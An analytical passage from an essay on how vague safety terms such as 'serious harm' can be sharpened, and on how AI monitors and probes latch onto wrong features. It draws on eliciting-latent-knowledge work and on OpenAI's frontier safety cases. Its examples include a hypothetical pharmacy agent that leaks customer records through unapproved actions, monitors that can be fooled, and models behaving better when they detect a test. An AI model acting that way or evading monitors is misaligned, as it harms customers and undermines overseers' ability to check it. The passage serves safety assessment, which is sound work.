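The first premise is only roughly true. The engineers who rated the driverless pod disagreed about whether a collision required strict safety measures or none. But the argument requires only a modest similarity between people. Two nurses may disagree about whether a 50-minute delay is serious, but neither would think the answer depends on the colour of the patient's shoes.

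Counting the possible rules supports the second premise, which is only that a model can learn a wrong rule. If cases differ in five yes-or-no features, there are 2⁵, or 32, kinds of case. If the labelled cases cover 20 of these kinds, a rule can give either answer for each of the other 12, so 2¹², or 4,096, different rules agree with every label. Most of these rules are bizarre, and training may rarely produce them, so experiments are needed to show how often a model learns a wrong one. The third premise is hard to deny, because a company that calls its system safe is making a claim about next year's users.

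Suppose a hospital wants a monitor that reads the internal state of its triage system and flags heart attack patients for whom a delay is a serious harm. As before, any cut-off from 20 to 180 minutes is a sharpening of "serious harm", so the hospital trains the monitor only on clear cases. The training records cover 300 daytime patients who waited less than 20 minutes and 100 night-time patients who waited more than 180 minutes because the department was short of staff. Since all the short waits were during the day and all the long ones were at night, the monitor can classify all 400 cases correctly by time of day alone, and this is what it happens to learn. The hospital then moves some doctors from the day shift to the night shift before the next 1,000 patients arrive.

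| Arrival | Delay | Training cases | Cases in use | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Under 20 minutes | 300 | 500 | No |
| Day | 20 to 180 minutes | 0 | 100 | No |
| Day | Over 180 minutes | 0 | 40 | No |
| Night | Under 20 minutes | 0 | 200 | Yes |
| Night | 20 to 180 minutes | 0 | 100 | Yes |
| Night | Over 180 minutes | 100 | 60 | Yes |

The monitor misses 40 of the 100 clearly serious delays and flags 200 delays that are clearly not serious. If the hospital's cardiologists agree on a cut-off of 60 minutes, they settle all 200 borderline cases for themselves. But their decision doesn't change any training labels, so retraining on the same records would produce the same monitor. The monitor's rule is not a sharpening of "serious harm", strict or lenient, because it gets clear cases wrong.

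The vagueness of "serious" also makes the error harder to notice. A tester who sees that the monitor does not flag a 90-minute delay at noon may put this down to a lenient but permissible reading of the word. A four-hour delay at noon would expose the problem, but only if she thinks to test one. The hospital could repair this monitor by adding long daytime delays and short night-time ones to the training data, but somebody would first have to suspect that the time of day matters. Nobody can list every such feature in advance, just as chemists could not foresee Waismann's strange gold.

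### Goals in an outdated ontology

The triage monitor learned the wrong feature from the start. A mismatch can also develop later, when an agent replaces its model of the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers define by the movement of atoms. If the agent then replaces classical physics with quantum theory, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not refer to them at all. The agent now has a better model of the room but no obvious way to tell whether it has achieved its goal.

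De Blanc proposed translating the goal from the old ontology to the new one. A function *U* assigns a value to every state in the old ontology, and a function φ maps each new state to old ones, with probabilities if the match is uncertain. The value of a new state *s* is then the expected value of *U*(φ(*s*)). To find φ, a program searches for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible.

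He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, so the agent should still go to the far right. It matched the new middle cell with the old second and third cells, with a probability of about one half each.

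This goal was easy to translate. If the agent had instead wanted to stand in the second cell from the left, the same translation would give the new second cell a value of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. The goal was precise in the old ontology, but the new one contains a cell that half fits it. The 0.5 comes only from the structure of the two corridors, not from a choice the programmers made. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and noted that it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

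### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies the problem to models whose ontology nobody designed. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show if the system carries out a given plan. A plan might let a thief replace the diamond with a fake while the camera still shows a diamond. The predictor can forecast that picture correctly only if its internal state somehow reflects the theft.

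The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using cases in which people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in training. A "direct translator" finds the diamond in the predictor's internal state and expresses the result in human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the video. The two give different answers only when a theft would fool the person, which is when the owner needs the truth.

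This problem has the same structure as the triage example, but it is harder to fix. The hospital could collect more labels, but here the two reporters agree on every case that people can label correctly from the video, so more of these labels would not distinguish them. Christiano and colleagues consider taking labels from someone who has secretly tampered with the camera and so knows more than the observers. Those labels would expose a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter that simulates an unusually thorough observer could still match them, and then miss a theft that exploits physics no human understands.

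The researchers use "ontology identification" for the special case in which the predictor reasons with a network of probabilities and the main task is to find which parts of it correspond to human concepts. A person might keep track of the diamond with a few options, such as "in the vault" and "in the robber's pack". If the predictor instead records what is at every point in space, the translation is simple, because the reporter can search the points for a diamond. The researchers worry more about mismatches in which the model's categories are neither finer nor coarser versions of ours and may have no short description.

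The work shows that training does not guarantee honest answers, but not how often it would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues set aside borderline cases and focus on answers that are unambiguously wrong. A complete solution would tell the owner whether the diamond is gone, but it would not settle whether a chipped diamond is still "the diamond".

### Harmfulness and refusal in three language models

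Researchers can look for such mismatches in existing models. At every layer, a language model computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for each token of text. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used activations from three open Llama and Qwen models to test whether a model represents "this request is harmful" and "I should refuse" as the same thing. The two usually occur together because developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers also examined harmful requests that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused.

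How the activations grouped depended on where they were read. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests the model accepted resembled those it refused, so the activations grouped mainly by harmfulness. At the end of the formatting markers that follow the request, they grouped mainly by whether the model refused.

The researchers then calculated the average difference between the models' activations on harmful and harmless requests, and shifted the activations for harmless requests in that direction. One such request asked how to kill the lights in a room, followed by the question of whether this could cause harm. The models tended to answer yes after a shift along the harmfulness direction, but still tended to answer no after a shift along the refusal direction.

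A developer who trains a monitor on requests that a model has refused could end up with one that detects refusal instead of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does, so a single word in a safety policy may correspond to several loosely related representations in a model. However, calling the direction "harmfulness" is an interpretation. Many of the harmful requests came from collections of blatant examples and many of the harmless ones from ordinary instructions, so the direction could partly reflect differences in topic or phrasing.

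### Harm probes on new kinds of request

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations, for example to flag harmful requests. Developers have begun to use probes, once research tools, as active safety monitors, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains. Probes can perform very well on familiar material. In *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026), probes on one Llama model achieved F1 scores of 83 to 99 per cent on three sets of test cases. An F1 score is high only if a classifier finds most harmful items and raises few false alarms.

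Probes perform much worse on unfamiliar material. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on seven open models. The probes were more than 98 per cent accurate on new requests from the same collections as the training data. On two other collections of harmful requests, they detected at most 43 per cent, and sometimes almost none.

Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests while keeping their structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless texts, but at most 17 per cent when GPT-4o also rephrased them. The probes had apparently relied on phrasing, which had the same role as the time of day in the triage example. The harmless training requests came from unrelated collections, so training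 did little to stop the probes from relying on phrasing.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) made the test harder by using 450 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a legitimate request on the same topic, such as spreading a malicious program and analysing it after an attack. He measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one. Probes on five models had an AUC of at least 0.996 on general collections, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At their original thresholds, the probes caught at least 94 per cent of the harmful requests but also blocked 69 to 99 per cent of the harmless ones.

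The probes seem to have learned something closer to "dangerous topic" than to "harmful request". When Schwarz trained new probes on matched pairs, they recovered the distinction in all three models he tried, so the activations already contained it. This suggests that a monitor can fail to match the human term even if the model's own concept matches it. Schwarz is the study's only author and labelled the requests himself after language models had written them. The study has not yet passed peer review, and only three of the five probes met all the criteria for failure he had set in advance.

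Careful training data reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on a collection in which harmless and harmful requests contain the same alarming words. The probes clearly did better than a classifier given only the text, so they were detecting more than vocabulary. On a second collection, they still flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

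An experiment at the security company Zenity gives a further reason not to take a probe's label literally. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after each user's message and read the activations at the end of the instruction. They used 13 collections and tested each probe on one it had not seen in training. The average AUC rose by 3.8 points when the instruction told a Llama model to classify the message as "malicious" or "benign", and by 3.6 points when it told the model to choose between "A" and "B" without explaining either letter. Naming the real categories did help when the probe was allowed very few false alarms. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect actual harmfulness.

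### Concepts that have no name

All these probes start from a human label, so they can't find a distinction that people have never made. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched for such distinctions in AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself. They extracted new chess concepts from it and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving these positions. People can therefore learn some concepts they lack, at least if they are experts in a game with fixed rules. Chess players can also check whether a concept helps them win, but a regulator has no similar test for whether the three weeks of short messages are a harm.

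Once people have learned a concept, they need a name for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue for new words that teach human concepts to machines and machine concepts to people. Their examples are a word that controls the length of a model's answers and another that makes the answers more varied. People already understand length and variety, so these examples are stronger evidence that new words can control a model than that they can explain an unfamiliar category. A new word would also have borderline cases. If the developer of the companion chatbot named the effect "aftersilence", regulators could discuss it, but someone would still have to decide how short the messages must be to count.

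*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* examines which of a model's internal representations correspond to words it could produce (Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models*, 2026, summarises the paper for general readers). For each token in the vocabulary, the researchers estimated how strongly the activations at a given layer tend to make the model produce it, immediately or later, and averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts. This produces a list of words for each point in the model's processing, including words that never appear in its answer. In a model the researchers had trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

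In one experiment, a model still wrote fluently when its representations of single-token concepts were suppressed, but it struggled with complex reasoning. This suggests that much of the model's flexible reasoning uses concepts people have words for, which is some evidence against a very large mismatch between its concepts and human terms. But most of the model's internal features lie outside this set. The basic method also starts from the vocabulary and finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, so a category without a name would be missing from the list or listed under the nearest word. Even if "harm" is on the list, this doesn't show that the model draws the boundary of harm where people do.

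### Counting deaths, human text and convergence

The worst harms arguably don't depend on a model's concepts, which is a good argument against the claim that mismatch makes safety rules meaningless. California's threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured stays the same whatever categories a model uses, and people can count deaths without inspecting the model's activations.

People can count victims only after a disaster, but a safety claim has to be made beforehand. If the claim relies on a model's forecasts or on a monitor, somebody has to translate the model's internal state into a number of deaths. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor that works with low-level physics and a reporter that has to output the number of people in a room. A visitor at the door could simply count them, but the reporter has to identify people among atoms or fields, which becomes more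 complicated with each further layer of description. The mismatch can therefore occur even with a term as precise as "the number of people in the room". Engineers can avoid the translation by running trials and counting the results themselves, as long as the trials resemble real use.

Another objection is that language models learn from human writing and therefore use human terms well. If they have also picked up our habits of comparison, the first premise of the argument applies to them too, and they should extend "harm" to new cases much as we do. This is probably true of many everyday cases, but the human simulator would also use "diamond" exactly as a person would. Christiano and colleagues warn that, as models improve, it may become less clear whether they are explaining their own beliefs or only predicting what a human would say, which matters when the human would be wrong.

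A model's skill with words also doesn't automatically carry over to a monitor. Schwarz's first probes missed the right distinction even though the activations they read contained it. The objection is therefore a better reason to trust a model's considered answer about an ordinary request than to trust a probe on the same model. It doesn't apply to systems like AlphaZero, which learned without human examples.

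Different models might also converge on similar concepts, and perhaps on ours, because they all describe the same world. De Blanc expected two ontologies to resemble each other for this reason. Tsatsos offers some support, having applied probes from four base models, without changes, to later models trained from the same bases. The direction that separates unsafe from safe requests had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC never fell by more than 0.015.

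Models with the same base have a common origin, so their similarity is weak evidence that unrelated models would converge. Tsatsos cites an earlier study of models with hidden harmful behaviour, in which a direction that detected this behaviour worked across models with the same base but not across models with different bases. Models with different bases may still share the concept, because two models can store the same concept in different coordinates, just as two maps can give the same town different grid references.

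Even if all models converged on the same category, it could differ from the human one. In Tsatsos's experiment, probes on all four base models flagged many harmless requests that sounded harmful. Models are also less likely to converge on the human category for "serious harm" than for a natural kind such as gold, because a model can predict an injury, its cost and the victim's complaints without having a category with the boundary a legislature chose.

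## Writing and checking a safety claim that contains a vague term

An engineer may have to defend the claim that "the system does not act autonomously in ways that create a serious risk of harm" before models acquire a legislature's concept of harm. She can rewrite the claim so that an assessor can use the system's records to check whether it is true.

An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contained a requirement of much the same form. To protect against critical risks, OpenAI needed dependable evidence that a model was "sufficiently aligned that it does not initiate" tasks of that risk level without explicit instructions. The newsletter ailabwatch objected in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the text did not explain how to tell whether a model met this condition or how much assurance was enough.

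### Words that requirements engineers avoid

Requirements engineers write down what a system must do, so that a supplier can build it and a customer can check the result. Their main technical standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), usually called 29148, has a section on the language of requirements. The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) publishes a guide to writing them. Altium, which sells electronics design software, lists rules that appear to come from the INCOSE guide. Under these rules, engineers avoid words like "some", "several", "nearly" and "about", and give every number a unit.

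Jama Software's *How to Avoid Ambiguous Requirements in Software Engineering* also warns against subjective words such as "significant" and open-ended instructions such as "minimize". One of its examples is a vehicle door that must open "immediately" when the vehicle stops. Nobody can test that requirement, but a tester with a stopwatch could check whether the door opens within two seconds.

The engineer's claim contains none of the vague words that Altium lists. Jama Software's categories would probably cover "serious", but might miss "autonomously" and "harm", which look like ordinary descriptive words. Such lists are more useful for finding vague quantities than vague categories, so she also has to check what each noun and verb covers. The rule about units also applies, because a risk of "1 in 1,000" means little without "per run" or "per year".

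A safety case has room for such details because, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan write in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it concerns a system "in a given context". Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, in which each claim is a box with lines to the arguments and evidence that support it. A separate symbol links a claim to its context, such as a definition, the version of the system or the conditions of use, and another marks assumptions. An assessor can follow the line from a claim containing "serious" to the word's definition and, if the definition changes, see which claims depend on it.

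The notation can't make a bad definition useful. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines several of its terms in footnotes. "Development" means designing, training and fine-tuning a system and applying safeguards to it, which helps an assessor decide whether a claim covers a particular activity. "Safe enough" means the system does not pose "unacceptable risk", which replaces one vague term with another.

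### Twelve sharpenings of one claim

All the numbers in this example are invented. A chain of pharmacies uses an AI agent to process repeat prescriptions, manage stock and write to customers. It has logs of 10,000 runs, each of which covers one task from start to finish. The engineer lists the readings of the vague words in her claim that she considers reasonable:

- "Harm" can mean bodily injury only, injury or damage to property, or either of these or a leak of confidential records.
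- An action can be "autonomous" if no employee approved it, or only if it also went beyond the task.
- A risk can be "serious" if the chance of harm is at least 1 in 1,000 per run, or only if it is at least 1 in 100.

Together these give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 sharpenings. Strictly speaking, the readings of "harm" and "autonomous" are different meanings rather than stricter and looser versions of one meaning, so the claim is ambiguous as well as vague. She can test it the same way for both.

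Every reading on the list has to classify the term's clear cases correctly. The definition of "severe harm" in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which refers to thousands of victims, would be a poor reading of "serious" for a pharmacy, because a good chance of killing one customer is clearly a serious risk. OpenAI avoids the problem by stating in a footnote that it uses "severe harm" in a special sense.

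Two pharmacists read the logs and estimate the chance of harm in each run. They find 15 runs that violate the claim on at least one sharpening, and all 15 involve actions that no employee approved.

| Runs | What the agent did | Beyond the task | Possible harm | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Postponed the delivery of a heart medicine | No | Injury | 1 in 500 |
| 2 | Listed usable skin cream for disposal | No | Damage to property | 1 in 20 |
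| 4 | Copied customers' records to an online folder without a password | Yes | Leak | 1 in 10 |
| 6 | Emailed a prescription to a customer's old address | No | Leak | 1 in 200 |

The engineer can now count the violations under each sharpening.

| "Autonomous" | "Serious" | Injury only | Injury or property | Injury, property or leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved | At least 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
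| Not approved | At least 1 in 100 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Not approved and beyond the task | At least 1 in 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Not approved and beyond the task | At least 1 in 100 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The claim fails on seven of the twelve sharpenings, and the log contains no violation on the other five. If "autonomous" only means "not approved", the claim fails on all three readings of "harm" with the lower threshold and on the two broader readings with the higher one. If "autonomous" also means that the action goes beyond the task, the claim fails only when leaks count as harm, whichever threshold applies. A supervaluationist would say that the claim, applied to this log, is neither true nor false.

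Ten of the 15 runs involve leaks, so the disagreement over whether a leak is a harm matters most. The chain should settle it before spending much time on the threshold for "serious".

### What an empty log can show

Suppose the chain had chosen one sharpening before anybody read the logs: an unapproved action with at least a 1 in 100 chance of bodily injury. The pharmacists then find no violations. If every run has the same chance *p* of a violation and the runs are independent, the chance of finding none in 10,000 runs is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* for which this chance is only 5 per cent:

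(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000

If the agent completes two million runs a year, the log is compatible with up to 600 violations a year. The engineer can't conclude from it that the agent "does not" do something, only that it does so rarely.

Even this conclusion depends on several assumptions. If the log consists of 100 requests that customers sent 100 times each in nearly the same words, it may provide little more evidence than 100 independent runs, and the bound rises to about 3 in 100. Future runs also have to resemble the logged ones, which is doubtful after a model update. A model may also behave better when it detects a test. Guidelines that OpenAI published in September recommend tracking this and setting thresholds that block training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The chain must also choose the sharpening before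 it sees the results. If it waits and then picks one of the five sharpenings with no violations, it can't claim 95 per cent confidence.

The bound applies to the event that the pharmacists label, which may not be the harm itself. They might recognise only 60 per cent of the actions that meet the definition, which is the share of clearly serious delays that the hospital's triage monitor caught. The bound on actual violations would then be 5 in 10,000 (3 ÷ 0.6). The log provides no bound on kinds of danger that the pharmacists never recognise, such as an interaction between two medicines that nobody has studied.

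Actions below the threshold can also cause injuries. A million runs that each have a 1 in 2,000 chance of injuring somebody would injure about 500 people, and none of those runs would violate the claim under any of the twelve sharpenings.

### Four policies for borderline runs

All 15 runs are violations on some sharpenings but not on others. The chain can deal with them in four ways.

| Policy | Result in the example | Cost | How it can fail |
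|---|---|---|---|
| Count every borderline run as a violation | 15 violations | Engineers work to prevent many actions that may be harmless | The agent asks for approval so often that employees approve everything without reading it |
| Require the claim to hold on every sharpening | The claim fails | Somebody has to list and test all the sharpenings | The company leaves out an awkward reading, or a critic adds a far-fetched one |
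| Send borderline runs to a named adjudicator | The chief pharmacist decides | 30 hours of work at two hours a run, and some delay | She decides similar cases differently, or favours her employer |
| Report a range | 0 to 15 violations | Readers have to work out what the range means | The company quotes 0, its critics quote 15 and nobody decides |

The verdict here is the same whether we count borderline runs as violations or require the claim to hold on every sharpening, because the broadest sharpening includes all 15 runs. The two methods can differ if a claim permits a limited number of violations. Suppose the limit is ten, and "serious" can mean either "likely" or "grave". Eight runs carry a likely but mild risk, and eight others carry a grave but unlikely one. Counting every borderline run gives 16 violations, but each sharpening gives only eight. Testing each sharpening separately is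 fairer to the company, because no single meaning of "serious" puts it over the limit.

An adjudicator needs a rule for what happens until she decides. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's rule for alerts about its most capable models. When a monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can determine within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They therefore treat an unclear case as a violation for the time being. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. The rule suits a training run, which the company can resume the next day, better than a pharmacy, where a pause could delay a patient's insulin.

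A range is the most informative result if it includes the statistical uncertainty. The 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000 for a sharpening with no violations and about 23 in 10,000 for the one with 15 violations. But a regulator deciding whether the agent may stay in use needs one answer.

The pharmacy chain could combine these policies. It would choose one sharpening for its formal claim, publish the range as well, and send the chief pharmacist any run that the definitions don't settle. The engineer might write:

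"When our pharmacies use version 4.2 of the agent, fewer than 12 runs in 10,000 contain an action that no employee approved and that has at least a 1 in 100 chance of injuring a person, damaging property or leaking a confidential record. These terms have the meanings in our definitions of 1 March 2027."

The existing log contains six such runs, which gives a 95% upper bound on their rate of just under 12 in 10,000. Since she chose the wording after seeing that log, she should test the claim on new runs. She could also try the definitions on a sample of readers, as Diver suggested. She still has to justify the limit of 12 in the chain, and she can't do that from a log.

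### Keeping definitions up to date

The engineer defined autonomy on the assumption that only people approve things. Suppose an employee lets her own AI assistant answer routine requests, and it approves a delivery change that she never sees. The definition doesn't settle whether an employee approved this action. The chain will face other unforeseen cases, so it needs a procedure for changing its definitions.

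A safety claim should give the date of every framework version it cites. For example, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the framework and listed long-range autonomy as a "research category", for risks that do not yet meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking. The same statement that a model "reaches the High level in no tracked category" therefore covers different dangers before and after the update.

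A claim that borrows a definition from another document also needs to give the date of that definition. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses "systemic" for both the catastrophic risks in California's SB 53 and the systemic risks in the EU AI Act. If California amends its definition, a company's claim about systemic risk could change meaning without the company editing it.

The chain should also keep a record of decided cases, with the facts and reasons for each. The chief pharmacist might decide that the assistant's approval doesn't count because the employee never saw the change. If an assistant later shows an employee a one-line summary before it approves an action, the pharmacist's earlier reason will help more than the verdict, because the new case depends on how much the employee has to know. The record also makes inconsistent decisions easier to find.

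It also needs a trigger for revision. One AI developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) calls for reassessment at least once a year or after material changes. A yearly date is easy to check, but somebody has to decide which changes are material. The chain could add countable triggers, such as a new tool for the agent or three cases in one quarter that the definitions failed to settle. A single case can be alarming enough to require a revision, so the chief pharmacist should also be able to demand one.

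When a definition changes, rechecking every claim made under the old one would be expensive, but leaving them all alone would let the company rely on a definition it has rejected. A reasonable rule is that an old claim remains tied to the definition it cites, but nobody may use it for a new decision after 90 days unless it also passes a test under the new definition. Suppose approvals by assistants no longer count, and the new definition raises the number of violations from six to nine. The chain should publish both numbers for a year so that readers don't mistake the change of definition for a decline in safety. Countries have the same difficulty when they compare statistics based on different definitions. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, OpenAI argued that different definitions of AI incidents make risks harder to compare, and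 proposed that standards include common severity levels and reporting thresholds.

### Steps that a conceptual mismatch undermines

People can list sharpenings, write definitions and record decisions without knowing how the agent represents harm. A mismatch between human and model concepts becomes a problem when a model, rather than the two pharmacists, labels the runs. Its labels may then follow features that have little to do with the agreed definition, which adds to the problems caused by the vague term.

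The upper bound is then unreliable, because it depends on the share of violations that the labelling model catches. The adjudicator also depends on the model, because she sees only the runs that reach her. Open texture becomes harder to deal with, because any unprecedented case that the model labels as normal never enters the record and can't trigger a revision. The agent may also behave well in the logged runs because of a feature that is absent from next year's runs.

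The chain can reduce these problems by having people read a random sample of the runs that the model passed. If they read 300 and find no violations, the upper bound on the violation rate for such runs is about 1 in 100, much weaker than 3 in 10,000. To get the stronger bound, they would have to read 10,000 runs, which would take more than 800 hours at five minutes each. Reading the runs also helps only with dangers that people can recognise from a log.

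In November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on capability that would make the development of more capable models depend on monitoring, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The first threshold would focus on whether developers can "reliably monitor" a model. One of the common benchmarks would be perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity is precise, but it doesn't measure the quality of a monitor, and two models could have the same perplexity even if one is much harder to monitor.

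### OpenAI's safety cases for frontier training

OpenAI has begun to use safety cases for its own training runs. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results.) The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation. The Indian Express reports that they apply only to this kind of training, not to internal or external deployment.

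The term "safety case" is unclear in the proposal. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and writes that the documentation would "ideally" reach that level. By November, according to Raj (2026) in *Stopped in 35 secs*, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. If a safety case can be approved without reaching the ideal, outsiders who learn that a job has one don't know how strong its argument is. OpenAI could remove this doubt by publishing its approval criteria.

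Another important term is "misalignment incident". The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, wants it to include attempts and intentions, even if a safeguard stops the model or the model gives up for strategic reasons. If the pharmacy's agent tries to send customers' records to a stranger and a firewall blocks the message, that is an incident under a definition based on attempts but not under one based on results. To use the definition based on attempts, though, the assessor would have to distinguish an attempt from a clumsy mistake.

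An outside review of OpenAI that began in November includes a claim about attempts. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi lists four claims that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, will assess. One is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use". "Subversion" also has borderline cases, such as an agent that skips a slow logging step to finish sooner. Apollo's reports will include the questions it couldn't assess, so it does not have to answer yes or no in every doubtful case.

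According to 卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on a Chinese financial news site, OpenAI would investigate the causes of serious misalignment incidents and publish the findings. How much the public learns would then depend on which incidents the company counts as "serious". This gives a company a reason to interpret the word narrowly, so the company should define it before there is an incident to classify.

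The proposed review process could help with all these terms. A colleague looks for gaps in the safety case and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. The dissenter could list the readings of "serious" or "incident" on which the case would fail. Each senior reviewer, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, can then veto the run. If the reviewers interpret the terms differently, their vetoes work much like requiring the claim to hold on every way of making the terms precise. This protection is weaker if senior managers all read the terms the same way. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff.

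OpenAI's guidelines also include a trigger for reconsidering a safety case. As 卜 explains, the company would start its plan for pausing the affected runs if it discovered a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw. An action that the definitions fail to classify could also trigger the plan, but only if somebody notices it. The monitoring system is supposed to miss few instances of known types of misaligned behaviour (high recall), but nobody can measure its recall for unknown types.

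Other parts of OpenAI's system are much more precise. Raj reports that OpenAI can stop a job within 35 seconds of being told to. That figure excludes the time taken to decide whether the model has done anything wrong, which is where vague terms cause delay. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) contains a more useful example, a commitment to train frontier models with "no live internet access". OpenAI can test this commitment by having its strongest models try to break out, without defining autonomy, seriousness or harm. The agent that queried a public chatbot in September would have violated it even if it harmed nobody. But the commitment covers only part of what the original sentence covered, because a model without internet access could still delete the company's own research data.
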